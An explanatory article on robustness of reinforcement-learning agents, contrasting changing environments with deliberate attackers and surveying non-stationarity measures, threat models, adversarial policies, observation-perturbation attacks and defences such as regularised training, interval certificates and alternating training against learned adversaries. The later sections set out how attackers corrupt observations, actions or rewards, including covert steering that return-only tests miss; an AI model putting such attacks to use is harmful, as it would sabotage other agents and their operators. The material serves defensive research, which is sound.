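# Robustness to Changing Environments and Robustness to Attackers: Two Separate Goals for Learned Agents

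## Agents, environments and the question of what to be robust to

In machine learning, robustness is a trained system's ability to keep working when conditions differ from those in training. An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, acts on them and receives the consequences. For an agent, robustness covers two goals. The first is to cope with changes in the world, such as a robot's joints wearing out, customers' habits shifting or a software company renaming a function. The second is to withstand an attacker, a party that chooses disturbances to make this particular agent fail or serve the attacker's ends. The two kinds of failure can look the same from outside, since in both the agent meets something new and does badly, but a method that prevents one may not prevent the other.

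### The standard model

Many learned agents come out of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error in which the program receives numerical rewards for what it does. The usual model of the agent's world is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and pays out a reward. In symbols:

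M = (S, A, P, R)

Here S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The dynamics of the environment, P(s′ | s, a), give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. The agent picks actions using a policy, usually written π, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward the agent collects over a period of time, often with later rewards counting for less. The aim of training is to find a policy with a high expected return.

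Few real agents see the full state. A walking robot has a camera image and some joint readings, but it cannot directly measure how slippery the floor is. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, therefore use the partially observable version of the model, in which the policy chooses actions from observations alone. This version also fits an agent built on a language model, whose observations are the text in its context and whose actions are the messages it writes and the software tools it calls.

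*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model assumes that P and R are fixed and that they do not depend on the policy. Both assumptions are easy to miss. The first fails when a joint rusts, and the second fails when anyone watches the agent and adjusts to it, with good or bad intentions.

### Policies that stop learning and policies that don't

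Developers commonly train a policy, freeze it, and deploy it. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this "train-then-fix". Their examples include AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and controllers that have steered stratospheric balloons. They argue that freezing worked in such cases because the environment did not change, or was easy to simulate, or the deployment was too short or too local for much to change. Over a longer run, a frozen policy tends to get worse until someone retrains it, and then it starts to get worse again. In a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusts, their frozen policy failed as friction increased, while a policy that kept learning maintained its performance.

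Some commercial systems keep learning while in use. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day. Releasing a model and collecting the data for its next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Behdin and colleagues report that this training cut the number of suggestions shown by 21% and raised the acceptance rate by 28%. The ride-hailing company Lyft has matched drivers with passengers using an online learner since 2021, which adds over $30 million a year in revenue.

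The two practices rest on different ideas of what learning is for. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al., 2023) contrasts learning as finding a solution with learning as endless adaptation, and defines continual reinforcement learning as the setting where the best agents never stop learning. Many problems fall outside that setting, including checkers, which a program has already solved and would not play better with more experience.

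A policy with fixed parameters can still react to events if it has a memory, which places it between a frozen policy and one that learns. Schott and colleagues note that recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next, can detect a change in the dynamics from a series of observations. A language model with fixed parameters does something similar when it reads an error message and tries another command. It is unsettled whether this amounts to continual learning. Behdin and colleagues leave open whether a finite amount of text is enough for an agent to explore and to work out which of its actions led to good results.

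The usual argument for freezing a policy is that it is safer, because engineers can test a fixed policy at length, catalogue its failures and know what they are releasing. Behdin and colleagues answer that conditions will change after testing, so a frozen policy will either degrade unsafely or need people to step in. That seems right for wear and changing tastes. But they limit their position to deployments where a reward signal is available and trustworthy. An attacker who can falsify the signal can use each update to teach the agent something false. Freezing the policy prevents this, but it also lets the attacker practise against an unchanging target for as long as they like.

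### Five blanks

Calling an agent robust is an incomplete claim. *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (Alderson and Doyle, 2010) defines robustness with bracketed terms to fill in. Under this definition, a property of a system is robust if it stays the same, by some measure, under a stated set of perturbations. Whether the property counts as robust can change with any of these terms. For example, a system may be robust to one set of perturbations and fragile to another.

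Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, give a definition of nearly the same form for machine learning. It has a target (what should stay stable, most often performance after deployment), a modifier (what varies), a domain (the range over which the modifier varies) and a tolerance (how far the target may move). The target is robust if no change within the domain moves it by more than the tolerance. Who causes the change comes up only later, in a list of questions for people who audit models, one of which is whether the environment adapts strategically to the model at the expense of its performance.

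A definition of robustness for an agent that acts over weeks or months should specify five things: what changes, who or what selects the change, how large the change may be, whether the agent may respond, and what its performance is compared with.

The easiest part to specify is what changes. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a set of test environments for robust reinforcement learning, can disturb the state the agent observes, the reward it observes, the action it tries to carry out, or the environment itself. Where the disturbance occurs affects how damage spreads. Schott and colleagues note that a false sensor reading alters the future only if it alters the agent's decision, whereas a change in the dynamics puts the agent in a different state and so affects everything after it.

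Knowing where a disturbance enters is not enough to identify its cause. According to Schott and colleagues, a misleading observation may come from an attacker, a difference between the real sensor and the simulated one, or a malfunction. Their general objective covers all three cases by averaging the return over the environments the agent is likely to meet, whether or not those environments depend on its policy. This is mathematically tidy, but it groups changes that happen regardless of the policy, such as the arrival of winter, with changes made by an attacker who has studied the policy.

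A change can depend on the agent's policy without being an attack. Trivedi and colleagues imagine competing restaurant-booking agents that learn to make phantom reservations, and the restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking. The overbooking depends on what the booking agents do and hurts them, but the restaurants are only trying to keep their tables filled. In Lyft's case, the change depends on the policy even without another party acting strategically, because every match moves a driver to another part of town and so changes which matches are available next. The entry for who or what selects the change therefore has to record both whether the change depends on the policy and whether anyone behind it wants the agent to fail.

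The size of a change needs a number and a unit. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, the length of a simulated robot's torso shifts from 0.3 to 0.5. Robustness to everything is not a useful goal. Worst-case training prepares a policy for the most damaging environment in a stated range. If that range is too wide, the policy has nothing to exploit and, as Schott and colleagues note, ends up choosing its actions uniformly at random.

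An agent's freedom to respond can range from none, through memory, to full retraining, and it interacts with the standard used to measure loss. Suppose a robot with a worn knee walks a third slower than it did when new. If no controller could make it walk faster with that knee, it has lost a third of its speed compared with its earlier record but nothing compared with the best policy for the worn robot. Both figures are correct, and a report that gives only one without identifying the standard could make the robot look broken or perfect. The acceptable loss also depends on the job. Freiesleben and Grote would allow far less for a system that supports clinical decisions than for one that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

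The table fills in the blanks for one changing environment and one attacker. The robot arm is an illustrative example, and its limits are invented. The hostile opponent comes from experiments described in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020), in which simulated humanoid robots play two-player games such as a penalty shoot-out.

| Blank | Factory arm with wearing joints | Humanoid facing a hostile opponent |
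|---|---|---|
| What changes | Friction in the joints, hence the dynamics | The opponent's movements, hence what the agent observes |
| Who or what selects the change | Mechanical wear, with no aim | A second policy, trained to beat this agent |
| How large it may be | Up to 20% more friction over a year | Any movement open to the opponent's simulated body |
| Whether the agent may respond | Yes, by learning from its errors | It may react within a game, but its policy stays fixed |
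| Standard of comparison | The best policy for the arm in its present condition | The agent's results against ordinary opponents |

Gleave's agents had learned by playing against copies of themselves, and they did well against ordinary opponents and ones that moved at random. The hostile policies reliably beat most of these agents after training for less than 3% as many time steps. In the penalty shoot-out, the hostile goalkeeper lay on the ground and moved in ways that led the kicker to take bad actions, without ever standing up or touching the kicker. A tester who had specified randomly moving opponents as the source of change would have correctly called the kicker robust to them.

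By 2017, safety researchers were listing changing environments and attackers as separate problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) included among its five accident problems distribution shift, which is any difference between the conditions an agent learned under and those it meets later. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) listed shift and adversaries separately. Other work groups them together. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) puts both under the heading "Robustness", and the "unified robust RL framework" of Gu and colleagues covers random noise, environmental shifts and deliberate attacks. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) also group simulation errors, noise and attacks in *RobustRLlib*, a library of robust reinforcement-learning algorithms, but they warn that robustness to one shift need not extend to others.

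### A delivery agent with two routes

A toy example shows how much can depend on one unspecified detail. A delivery agent makes one trip each morning by one of two routes. Route B delivers the parcel on time with probability 0.7 every day of the year. Route A delivers it on time with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, which may change within that range. An on-time parcel earns a reward of 1 and a late one earns 0, so the return over a year is the number of on-time deliveries. As an MDP, the problem is nearly trivial, with one state and two actions. The only difficulty is that the agent cannot see Route A's current reliability, which may be better or worse than Route B's.

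Route A's reliability could vary between 0.6 and 0.9 for two different reasons, with Route B the same in both cases. Snow might slow Route A in January and clear by May, whichever way the agent drives. Or a rival firm might block part of the road on mornings when it expects the agent to come that way. A late parcel looks the same to the agent in either case, but only the rival chooses its actions based on the agent's policy and works against it.

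A manager who asks for an agent "robust to changes on Route A" has not said which of these changes to prepare for. The manager also has not said whether the agent may switch roads after a bad week or must settle on a rule before the first morning and keep to it. The standard for judging the agent is also unspecified. The manager could compare the year's total with what Route B alone would have brought, with the better of the two roads over the whole year, or with the record of a driver who knew every morning which road was better that day.

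## What makes an environment non-stationary

In a non-stationary environment, at least one of the dynamics P and the rewards R changes over time, whereas the standard model assumes both are fixed. Whichever changes needs a time index, written P_t(s′ | s, a) for the dynamics and r_t(s, a) for the average reward. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that adapt through the text or history they read while their parameters stay fixed. It also adds a time index to the observations and the available actions, because a sensor can drift and a tool can disappear.

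An environment can look different at every step and still be stationary, as long as the rule behind it stays fixed. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) give the example of obstacles that move one cell at every step in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent sees a new picture each time, but the environment has not changed because the obstacles follow the same rule. The environment changes if they start moving two cells per step, or at random. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* that the expected return of any given policy is constant in a fixed environment.

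### What changes, when, and what the data show

Wibowo and colleagues separate three matters that the phrase "distribution shift" often runs together. To find what changed, they break one step of interaction into factors, where o is the observation:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′)

The first factor counts as a separate source of change only at the start of an episode, because the dynamics produce every later state. Each factor can change on its own, as the warehouse robot example in the table shows.

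| Component | Factor | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | p(s) at the start | The robot begins its shift at a different dock |
| Observation | p(o \| s) | Someone knocks the camera askew |
| Execution of the policy | p(a \| s, o) | A cheaper chip rounds numbers, so the same parameters give different actions |
| Dynamics | p(s′ \| s, a) | The floor becomes slippery |
| Reward | p(r \| s, a, s′) | The manager starts to value speed over care |

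The boundaries between the rows depend on convention. Suppose a motor pushes harder than the policy commanded. Wibowo and colleagues class this as a change in the dynamics, because they define a as the action the policy chose, before the motor distorted it. Gu and colleagues put disturbed actions in a separate category in their test environments. The same motor fault can therefore fall into different categories in two evaluations.

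An environment may change between training and deployment, during operation, or both. If a robot learns on dry floors and then works on a floor that is always wet, its environment differs from training but is stationary. If the floor gets wet while the robot is working, the environment is non-stationary. Run and Ding warn that success in the first case does not guarantee success in the second. An agent that handles an unfamiliar fixed task well may still fail when the task changes partway through, because its recent experience no longer matches its environment.

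An agent's data can change even when its environment does not. An agent that learns to prefer one aisle will record more trips down that aisle, although nothing in the warehouse has changed. The environment can also change without affecting what the agent first observes. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7 and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera image is mirrored. The agent sees "left" 70% of the time in both periods because the two changes cancel out. It can detect them only when it moves and the picture shifts the wrong way. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) similarly notes that an agent's faulty perception can look like a changing world while the physics stays the same.

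### Patterns of change

Changes also differ in how they happen over time. A landslip on the delivery agent's Route A would be an abrupt change, and the road surface breaking up over several years would be a gradual one. A market that blocks the road every Saturday is a periodic change. Closures for football matches recur, but at irregular intervals.

Patterns of change can overlap. Much of the earlier work models change as a series of separate tasks with sudden switches between them. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) instead lets a hidden parameter drift gradually and sometimes return to old values, so the change is both gradual and recurring. The pattern determines which memories are worth keeping. An agent should discard its old experience after a permanent change, but if the old conditions will return, it would have to relearn whatever it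 discarded.

Run and Ding list "adversarial" change as a temporal pattern, alongside abrupt and gradual change. This seems to be a category mistake, because "adversarial" describes who chooses the change rather than how it unfolds over time. An attacker can strike suddenly, slowly or at regular intervals.

### Whether the agent finds out

*NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit of simulated changing environments organised around four questions: what changes, how it changes, whether the agent can detect the change, and whether the agent learns the new value.

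Their example is Frozen Lake, a simple game in which the agent crosses a grid of ice and sometimes slips. The agent moves in its intended direction with probability θ₁, until the ice becomes more slippery and the probability falls to θ₂. What changes is the dynamics, through a single number. The change may be one jump, a series of jumps during a crossing, or a new value for each crossing. The last two questions separate three situations:

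- The agent receives no signal and continues to act as if the probability were θ₁.
- The agent learns that the ice has changed, but not by how much.
- The agent learns θ₂ itself, though it may not have time to train a new policy.

Even in the third situation, the agent does not learn how the ice will change next. Keplinger and colleagues sorted eleven earlier models by these questions and found that only two gave the agent the new value. All eleven let the rewards, the dynamics or both change, but none let the observations change.

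The toolkit updates the parameter by a rule of the form θ_{t+1} = f(θ_t, t), which does not include the agent's actions. The rule therefore suits changes such as snow, but not a road that wears out as the agent drives on it, or a rival who reacts to where the agent goes.

### How much change

The usual measure of the amount of change comes from a simpler problem, the multi-armed bandit. A bandit has one state and several actions, or arms, and in each round the agent sees only the reward of the arm it picks. The delivery agent's two routes form a bandit with two arms. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, write μ_k(t) for the mean reward of arm k in round t and define the variation over T rounds as:

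V = Σ max_k |μ_k(t + 1) − μ_k(t)|, summed over t = 1, …, T − 1

The variation budget is a cap on this sum. Suppose Route A is reliable with probability 0.9 in autumn, drops to 0.6 with the first snow and returns to 0.9 in spring, while Route B stays at 0.7. The variation for the year is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. If the snow builds up over thirty days and lowers Route A's reliability by 0.01 a day, the total is still 0.6. If Route A switches between 0.9 and 0.6 every morning, there are 364 changes of 0.3 and the variation is 109.2. Route A's reliability stays between 0.6 and 0.9 in all three cases, so we can infer little about the total change from a limit on the range.

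The variation is the sum, over rounds, of the largest change in any one arm's mean reward. In an example from Besbes and colleagues, 64 rounds are divided into four blocks of 16. In each block one arm has a mean reward of 0.75 and the others have 0.5, and the environment chooses which arm is good at the start of each block. When the good arm changes, one mean falls by 0.25 and another rises by 0.25, but this adds only 0.25 to the sum. With three boundaries between blocks, the variation is at most 0.75, within their budget of 1.

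The variation does not show whether the agent needs to act differently. If Route A falls from 0.9 to 0.75, the variation is 0.15 and Route A is still the better road. If it falls from 0.71 to 0.69, the variation is only 0.02 but Route B is now better, although an agent that stays on Route A loses just 0.01 deliveries per trip. The variation also does not depend on whether someone caused the change deliberately. A rival who blocks the road for the same months as the snow, with the same effect, also produces a variation of 0.6.

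In a full MDP, both the rewards and the dynamics can change. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives each its own budget, while Run and Ding add the two together. The sum is simpler, but it depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the decision problem, but it makes the reward part of the sum ten times as large.

### One bandit, two verdicts

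*A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) shows that there may be more than one correct reward distribution at time t, whereas the discussion so far assumes there is only one.

The example has two arms. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 in every round. For arm 2, the environment tosses a fair coin before each round and sets a number θ to 1 after heads or 0 after tails. The arm then gives a reward of 1 with probability θ. The agent does not see the coin.

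In one description, θ is the arm's payout probability in that round. θ changes between rounds half the time, so the reward distribution changes and the bandit is non-stationary. The other description averages over the coin tosses. Because the tosses are independent, arm 2 pays 1 with probability 0.5 in every round, whatever happened before, so the bandit is stationary.

Both descriptions meet the formal requirement that, given the sequence of distributions, the rewards are independent and each follows the distribution for its round. The variation therefore depends on which description is used. Over 100 rounds, its expected value is 49.5 under the first and zero under the second, although the agent's experience is identical. One could even say that each round's distribution puts all its probability on the reward that came out, and then any arm with random payouts would count as changing.

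Liu and colleagues remove the ambiguity by defining stationarity without reference to the distributions that rewards are drawn from. A bandit is stationary if, for any finite list of actions and any two ways of assigning them to distinct time steps, the resulting rewards have the same joint distribution. In the coin example, the rewards are independent payouts with probability 0.8 for arm 1 and 0.5 for arm 2, no matter which rounds one picks, so the bandit is stationary.

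Suppose instead that the environment keeps θ from round to round and tosses the coin again only with probability q. The repaired definition counts this as change when q is strictly between 0 and 1. If q is 0.1, for example, the probability that arm 2 pays in two consecutive rounds is 0.475, but for two rounds ten steps apart it is about 0.337, because the coin is more likely to have been tossed again in between. The joint distribution depends on which rounds one picks, so the bandit is non-stationary. The bandit is stationary at both extremes, because the probability is 0.25 at any distance if q is 1 and 0.5 at any distance if q is 0.

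Statisticians would call the middle case, the bandit with q = 0.1, stationary. As Chandak and colleagues note, in the study of time series "stationary" means that the distribution of a stretch of data stays the same when the whole stretch is shifted in time. The bandit meets this definition because rewards ten steps apart are related in the same way whenever they occur.

The repaired definition also classifies two bandits the same way if no agent could tell them apart. For example, one bandit might toss a separate coin for each arm, while another uses a single coin for all the arms in every even round. An agent that sees only one arm's reward per round cannot detect the difference, and both bandits count as stationary. The definition covers an adversary who fixes the whole sequence of rewards in advance, but not a rival who studies the delivery agent's habits, because rewards in this kind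 of bandit do not react to the agent's choices.

### Moving the change into a hidden state

The bandit with q = 0.1 also follows a fixed rule, which is to keep θ nine times in ten and otherwise toss again. If θ is part of the state, the dynamics never change and the agent merely lacks a view of the whole state. *Adaptive World Models* (2024) notes that in theory the partially observable model can absorb slow changes in this way. On paper the trick works for any change, because one can make the time itself part of the state:

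P̃((s′, t + 1) | (s, t), a) = P_t(s′ | s, a)

The new dynamics P̃ have no time index, so every changing environment is equivalent to a fixed one. Chandak and colleagues accept this and explain why it may not help. The agent's whole life becomes one long episode. The usual methods for such an episode assume that the agent can return to any state, but it can't return to an earlier time. Their example is health care, where nobody can rerun past decades with different treatments.

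Milder forms of non-stationarity also cause problems. An environment that switches among a few hidden modes can be expressed as an equivalent partially observable model, but *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* (2020) reports that solving such models is PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm's running time stays manageable as the problem grows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (Xie, Harrison and Finn, 2020) objects that the general model leaves out structure in the change that an agent could exploit.

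It is more useful to ask whether the change follows a rule the agent could learn in the time it has. Chandak and colleagues assume what they call higher-order stationarity, meaning that the environment changes but the way it changes is fixed. This is plausible when a joint wears down, but much less so when a software company renames a function, since the old names give no clue to the new one.

The rule may also involve the agent. Chandak and colleagues call a change passive if only outside factors cause it, active if the agent's past actions cause it, and hybrid if both do. In their example, a robot gets a daily reward of 8 for walking to its task or 10 for running, but running wears out its motors and lowers both rewards from the next day on. If the robot always walks, its reward stays at 8. Suppose each run cuts all later rewards by 5%. Running still gives a higher reward than walking on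 any given day, so a method that attributes the wear to outside causes will have the robot run every day. By the sixth day, the robot's daily reward is lower than if it had always walked, and by the eleventh, its total is lower too.

### Other agents that learn

Another learner can make an agent's environment change even when the physical world does not. Suppose a second firm's van sometimes uses Route A. If the delivery agent takes Route A, it arrives on time with probability 0.6 on mornings when the van is there and 0.9 on other mornings. If the van takes Route A with probability x, the agent's overall chance of arriving on time by that route is 0.9 − 0.3x. As the van learns to use Route A more often and x rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the agent's chance falls from 0.84 to 0.66, which is below Route B's 0.7.

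In general, if the other agent picks action b with probability π′_t(b | s), the first agent faces these dynamics:

P_t(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π′_t(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

P is fixed, but P_t changes whenever π′_t does. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls what one agent faces its "perspective environment", and points out that the agent's expected return can change even when the underlying environment and its own policy stay fixed. Other learners therefore count as change from one agent's point of view. They need not from a joint point of view, because a model that includes every agent's policy and learning rule in the state is fixed again, but such a model is rarely practical. *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* notes that models with hidden modes assume a few modes that seldom switch, whereas learning agents can have a vast number of possible policies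 and may change them constantly.

The other agent's learning makes the environment non-stationary, whether or not that agent is hostile. If an opponent's policy is frozen, π′_t is constant and so is P_t, even if the opponent is hostile. The hostile goalkeeper in Gleave's penalty shoot-outs had finished training before the test games. The kicker faced a different opponent from those it had trained against, so its environment changed between training and deployment, but that environment was stationary during the games.

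## What makes a disturbance an attack, and how agents are defended

The hostile goalkeeper in Gleave's penalty shoot-outs counts as an attacker, even with a frozen policy, because its training selected movements that made one particular kicker fail. Training against a kicker with different habits would have produced a different goalkeeper. A disturbance is an attack rather than bad luck if it would have been different had the agent's policy been different. By this test, the rival firm's roadblocks are an attack, while the snow on the delivery agent's Route A is bad luck.

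In symbols, let ν be the rule that produces the disturbances, and let V(π, ν) be the expected return of policy π when ν acts on it. Weather has the same ν for every π. An attacker who wants the return to be as low as possible chooses from the set N of rules open to it:

ν*(π) ∈ argmin V(π, ν), over all ν in N

The attacker's choice is a function of the policy, so a developer who changes π also changes what π will face.

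This dependence can make the same number of disturbances more harmful. For example, an agent might alternate between two routes, with Route A blocked on half the mornings of the year. Its probability of delivering on time is 0.6 on Route A when blocked, 0.9 on Route A when clear, and 0.7 on Route B. If the blockages fall at random, the agent's average is 0.725. A rival who puts every blockage on a Route A morning lowers the average to 0.65, which means about 27 more late parcels a year. An agent that took Route A every morning would average 0.75 in both cases, because the timing of the blockages would not matter.

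The test rules out luck but does not prove hostility, as the example of the overbooking restaurants showed. A disturbance is an attack only if it has this dependence and is intended to make the agent fail or to exploit it.

The test also excludes some things that people would call attacks. A vandal who scatters nails on every road in town means harm, but would have scattered the same nails whatever the delivery agent did, so for the agent the nails are like weather. The same holds when someone takes an attack developed against one program and tries it unchanged on another, because the second program faces an unusual opponent that nobody tailored to it.

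### What a threat model specifies

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, what it knows, what it can alter and by how much. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the attacker its own reward function. If that function is the negative of the agent's reward, the attacker wants the agent to do badly. The attacker may instead earn a reward each time the agent picks the action the attacker wanted. Such an attacker might steer a delivery van past a particular shop every day without making any parcels late, and a test that measured only the agent's return would miss the attack.

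Attackers differ in how much they know about the agent, from everything to almost nothing. An attacker with white-box access has the network's parameters and can calculate which small change to an input will change the output most. Schott and colleagues call attacks based on this calculation the greatest threat to neural networks under white-box access. An attacker with black-box access sees only how the agent behaves. Other attackers have intermediate access; for example, they may be able to run the network on any input but not read its parameters.

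McMahan and colleagues also describe the order of events within a single step, which gives an attacker four places to interfere. The table adds a fifth, another player, because the goalkeeper interfered that way.

| Where the attacker acts | What it changes | How the damage spreads |
|---|---|---|
| State of the environment | Where the agent or an object really is | Through the observation, the reward and the next state |
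| Observation | What the agent sees | Only through the action the agent then picks |
| Action | What the environment receives from the agent | Through the reward and the next state, however well the agent chose |
| Reward | The score the agent receives | Not through the actions of a frozen policy, but a learning agent may learn the wrong thing |
| Another player | That player's own moves, within the rules | Through the shared state, and so through what the agent sees |

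In one example, a robot has 20 moves to cross a 10 × 10 grid from corner to corner. It earns 1 for reaching the goal, 1 for each further move it stays there, and −20 whenever it enters a lava cell. Its best route earns 3. The attacker can interfere only in two unmonitored regions of the grid, and the route passes through one of them. False observations reduce the total to −100, and altered actions reduce it to −160. Moving the robot directly does the least damage, although it looks like the most powerful attack. It reduces the total only to 0, because the robot leaves the lava at once.

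The size limit is usually a set B(s) of permitted changes for each state s, which might allow every sensor reading to shift by at most ε. McMahan and colleagues justify such limits on the grounds that an attack must be physically possible and hard to notice, so a doctored camera image, for example, has to resemble the real one.

### Committing in advance and reacting

A threat model should also specify when the attacker chooses its actions. The rival who blocks Route A every other morning could list all the dates beforehand, as long as it knew the agent's rule. An attacker who commits in advance can therefore still tailor its plan to the agent's policy, but it cannot respond to events as they happen.

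Choosing routes at random protects the agent only from an attacker who must act before seeing its choice. Suppose the agent tosses a coin each morning to choose its route. An attacker who lists the blockages in December cannot match them to the tosses, so with half the mornings blocked, the agent is back to an average of 0.725. But a rival with a lookout can wait until the van turns onto Route A and then block the road ahead, which brings the average down to 0.65 again.

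### Training against false observations

Most work on defending reinforcement-learning agents concerns false observations. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models this problem as a state-adversarial MDP. When the true state is s, the attacker shows the agent another state ν(s) from the permitted set B(s). The agent picks its action from π(a | ν(s)), but the environment transitions from the true state s. A car can hit a wall this way if its satellite positioning is slightly off, even though the error doesn't change the actual position of the car or the wall.

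For a fixed policy, they show how to calculate the return under the worst such attacker by repeatedly updating an estimate for each state until the estimates settle. Finding the best policy is harder. A randomised policy can beat every deterministic one, whereas an ordinary MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy. There may also be no policy that is best from every starting state, because protecting the return from one state can lower it from another. In their three-state example, an attacker who swaps the states around reduces the return of the policy that is optimal without an attacker to zero, while a policy that acts at random still earns some return.

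They do prove a limit on the damage. Let V_π(s) be the normal expected return from state s, and Ṽ_π(s) the return under the worst attacker. Then:

max_s [V_π(s) − Ṽ_π(s)] ≤ α · max_s max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} D_TV(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

α = 2[1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] · R_max

D_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of actions. R_max is the largest absolute reward, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. An agent that acts almost the same way under every permitted false observation cannot lose much reward.

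The constant α is very large, though. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 19,802, but no policy can lose more than 200 because all returns lie between −100 and 100. The bound is therefore informative only if false observations shift the action probabilities by less than about 1%. Its main use is to justify a training method.

That method adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss L_RL:

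L(θ) = L_RL(θ) + κ Σ_s max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} D(π_θ(· | s), π_θ(· | ŝ))

Here θ is the network's parameters, D measures the difference between two distributions over actions, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. For each state the agent visited, the algorithm searches for the permitted false observation that most changes its behaviour. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce this change while still improving the return. For a robot with continuous actions and a fixed amount of randomness, D is the squared distance between the two average actions, scaled by that randomness.

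Earlier researchers had tried the simpler method of attacking the agent during training so that it would learn from the experience. In the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, this raised the score under attack only from −21 to −5. Zhang and colleagues found that the method often made training unstable or failed against stronger attacks. Their penalty significantly improved robustness across ten environments, and in several of them the agent also did better without an attacker.

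### Interval bounds and what a certificate covers

A search for the worst false observation can fail to find it. RADIAL, which Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2021), calculates bounds instead. It replaces each input with an interval and passes the intervals through the network. Suppose one unit computes 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. The smallest possible result is 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2 and the largest is 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8, so the next layer receives the interval from 1.2 to 1.8.

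Each action ends up with a lowest and a highest possible value. If the value of "left" is between 4.1 and 5.0 and the value of "right" is between 3.2 and 3.9, no permitted disturbance can make the agent choose "right". If the upper end for "right" were 4.3, the intervals would overlap and the choice might change. RADIAL trains the network on a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and a penalty for overlap. The penalty is heavier when the other action is much worse, because switching between two equally good actions does little harm.

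When the intervals do not overlap, the calculation proves that no disturbance in the permitted set changes the agent's action at that observation. This proof is called a certificate, and it covers any attack within the set, including ones not yet invented. If it holds at every state the agent could visit, an attacker restricted to that set cannot affect the return.

But a certificate for readings that are off by 0.01 doesn't cover readings that are off by 0.02, or a motor that doesn't follow commands correctly. It also doesn't show that the certified action is a good one. The intervals are also wider than necessary. If two units both output x, and x lies between 0 and 1, the method puts their difference between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. The method may therefore fail to certify an action because its intervals are too wide, even when the agent has no real weakness.

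Sometimes a policy can't perform well and also ignore small errors in its observations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, give the example of an agent crossing a grid with traps. The agent picks its actions from a simple table, not a neural network. An attacker that can show it any neighbouring cell in place of its real one can still send it into a trap repeatedly. The right move differs from one cell to the next, so an agent that reacts only to the current observation can't both navigate well and ignore one-cell errors.

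### Training against a learned attacker

Memory can help an agent resist an attack, because a false position may not fit with where the agent was a moment ago. The same 2021 paper uses this defense in ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries).

ATLA alternates between training an attacker and training the agent against it, freezing one while the other learns. While the agent's policy is frozen, the agent and its environment together form an ordinary MDP for the attacker. The attacker's action is the false observation it shows the agent, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can therefore train the attacker, without access to the agent's parameters. While the attacker is frozen, the agent faces a partially observable problem, where the best action can depend on the past. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the agent a recurrent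 network, and found this agent more robust than one that responds only to the current observation.

The learned attacker was much stronger than earlier attacks. One earlier attack made two simulated walking robots stop, so they collected less than a tenth of their normal reward. The learned attacker made them run the wrong way and collect a large negative reward. Agents trained with the previous year's penalty had looked robust against the older attacks, but the learned attacker reduced their reward further.

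Zhang and colleagues call this attacker "optimal" in quotation marks because it is a trained network and may not find the worst disturbance. The agent's return under any attack is an upper limit on its worst-case return, since a better attacker could push it lower. A certificate gives a lower limit. When the two limits are far apart, the agent's robustness remains largely unknown.

### Attack and defence as a game

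Alternating training has no guaranteed end point, since each side answers the other's latest version. McMahan and colleagues ask what the agent should do if it has to settle on a policy first and the attacker then finds the best response. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits and the other replies. Let BR(π) be the attacker's best responses to π. The agent looks for:

π* ∈ argmax_π min_{ν ∈ BR(π)} V(π, ν)

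The definition makes the attacker depend on the policy. It also avoids a problem with training against one announced attack, where an attacker could lie about its method to get the defender to adopt a policy that suits the attacker.

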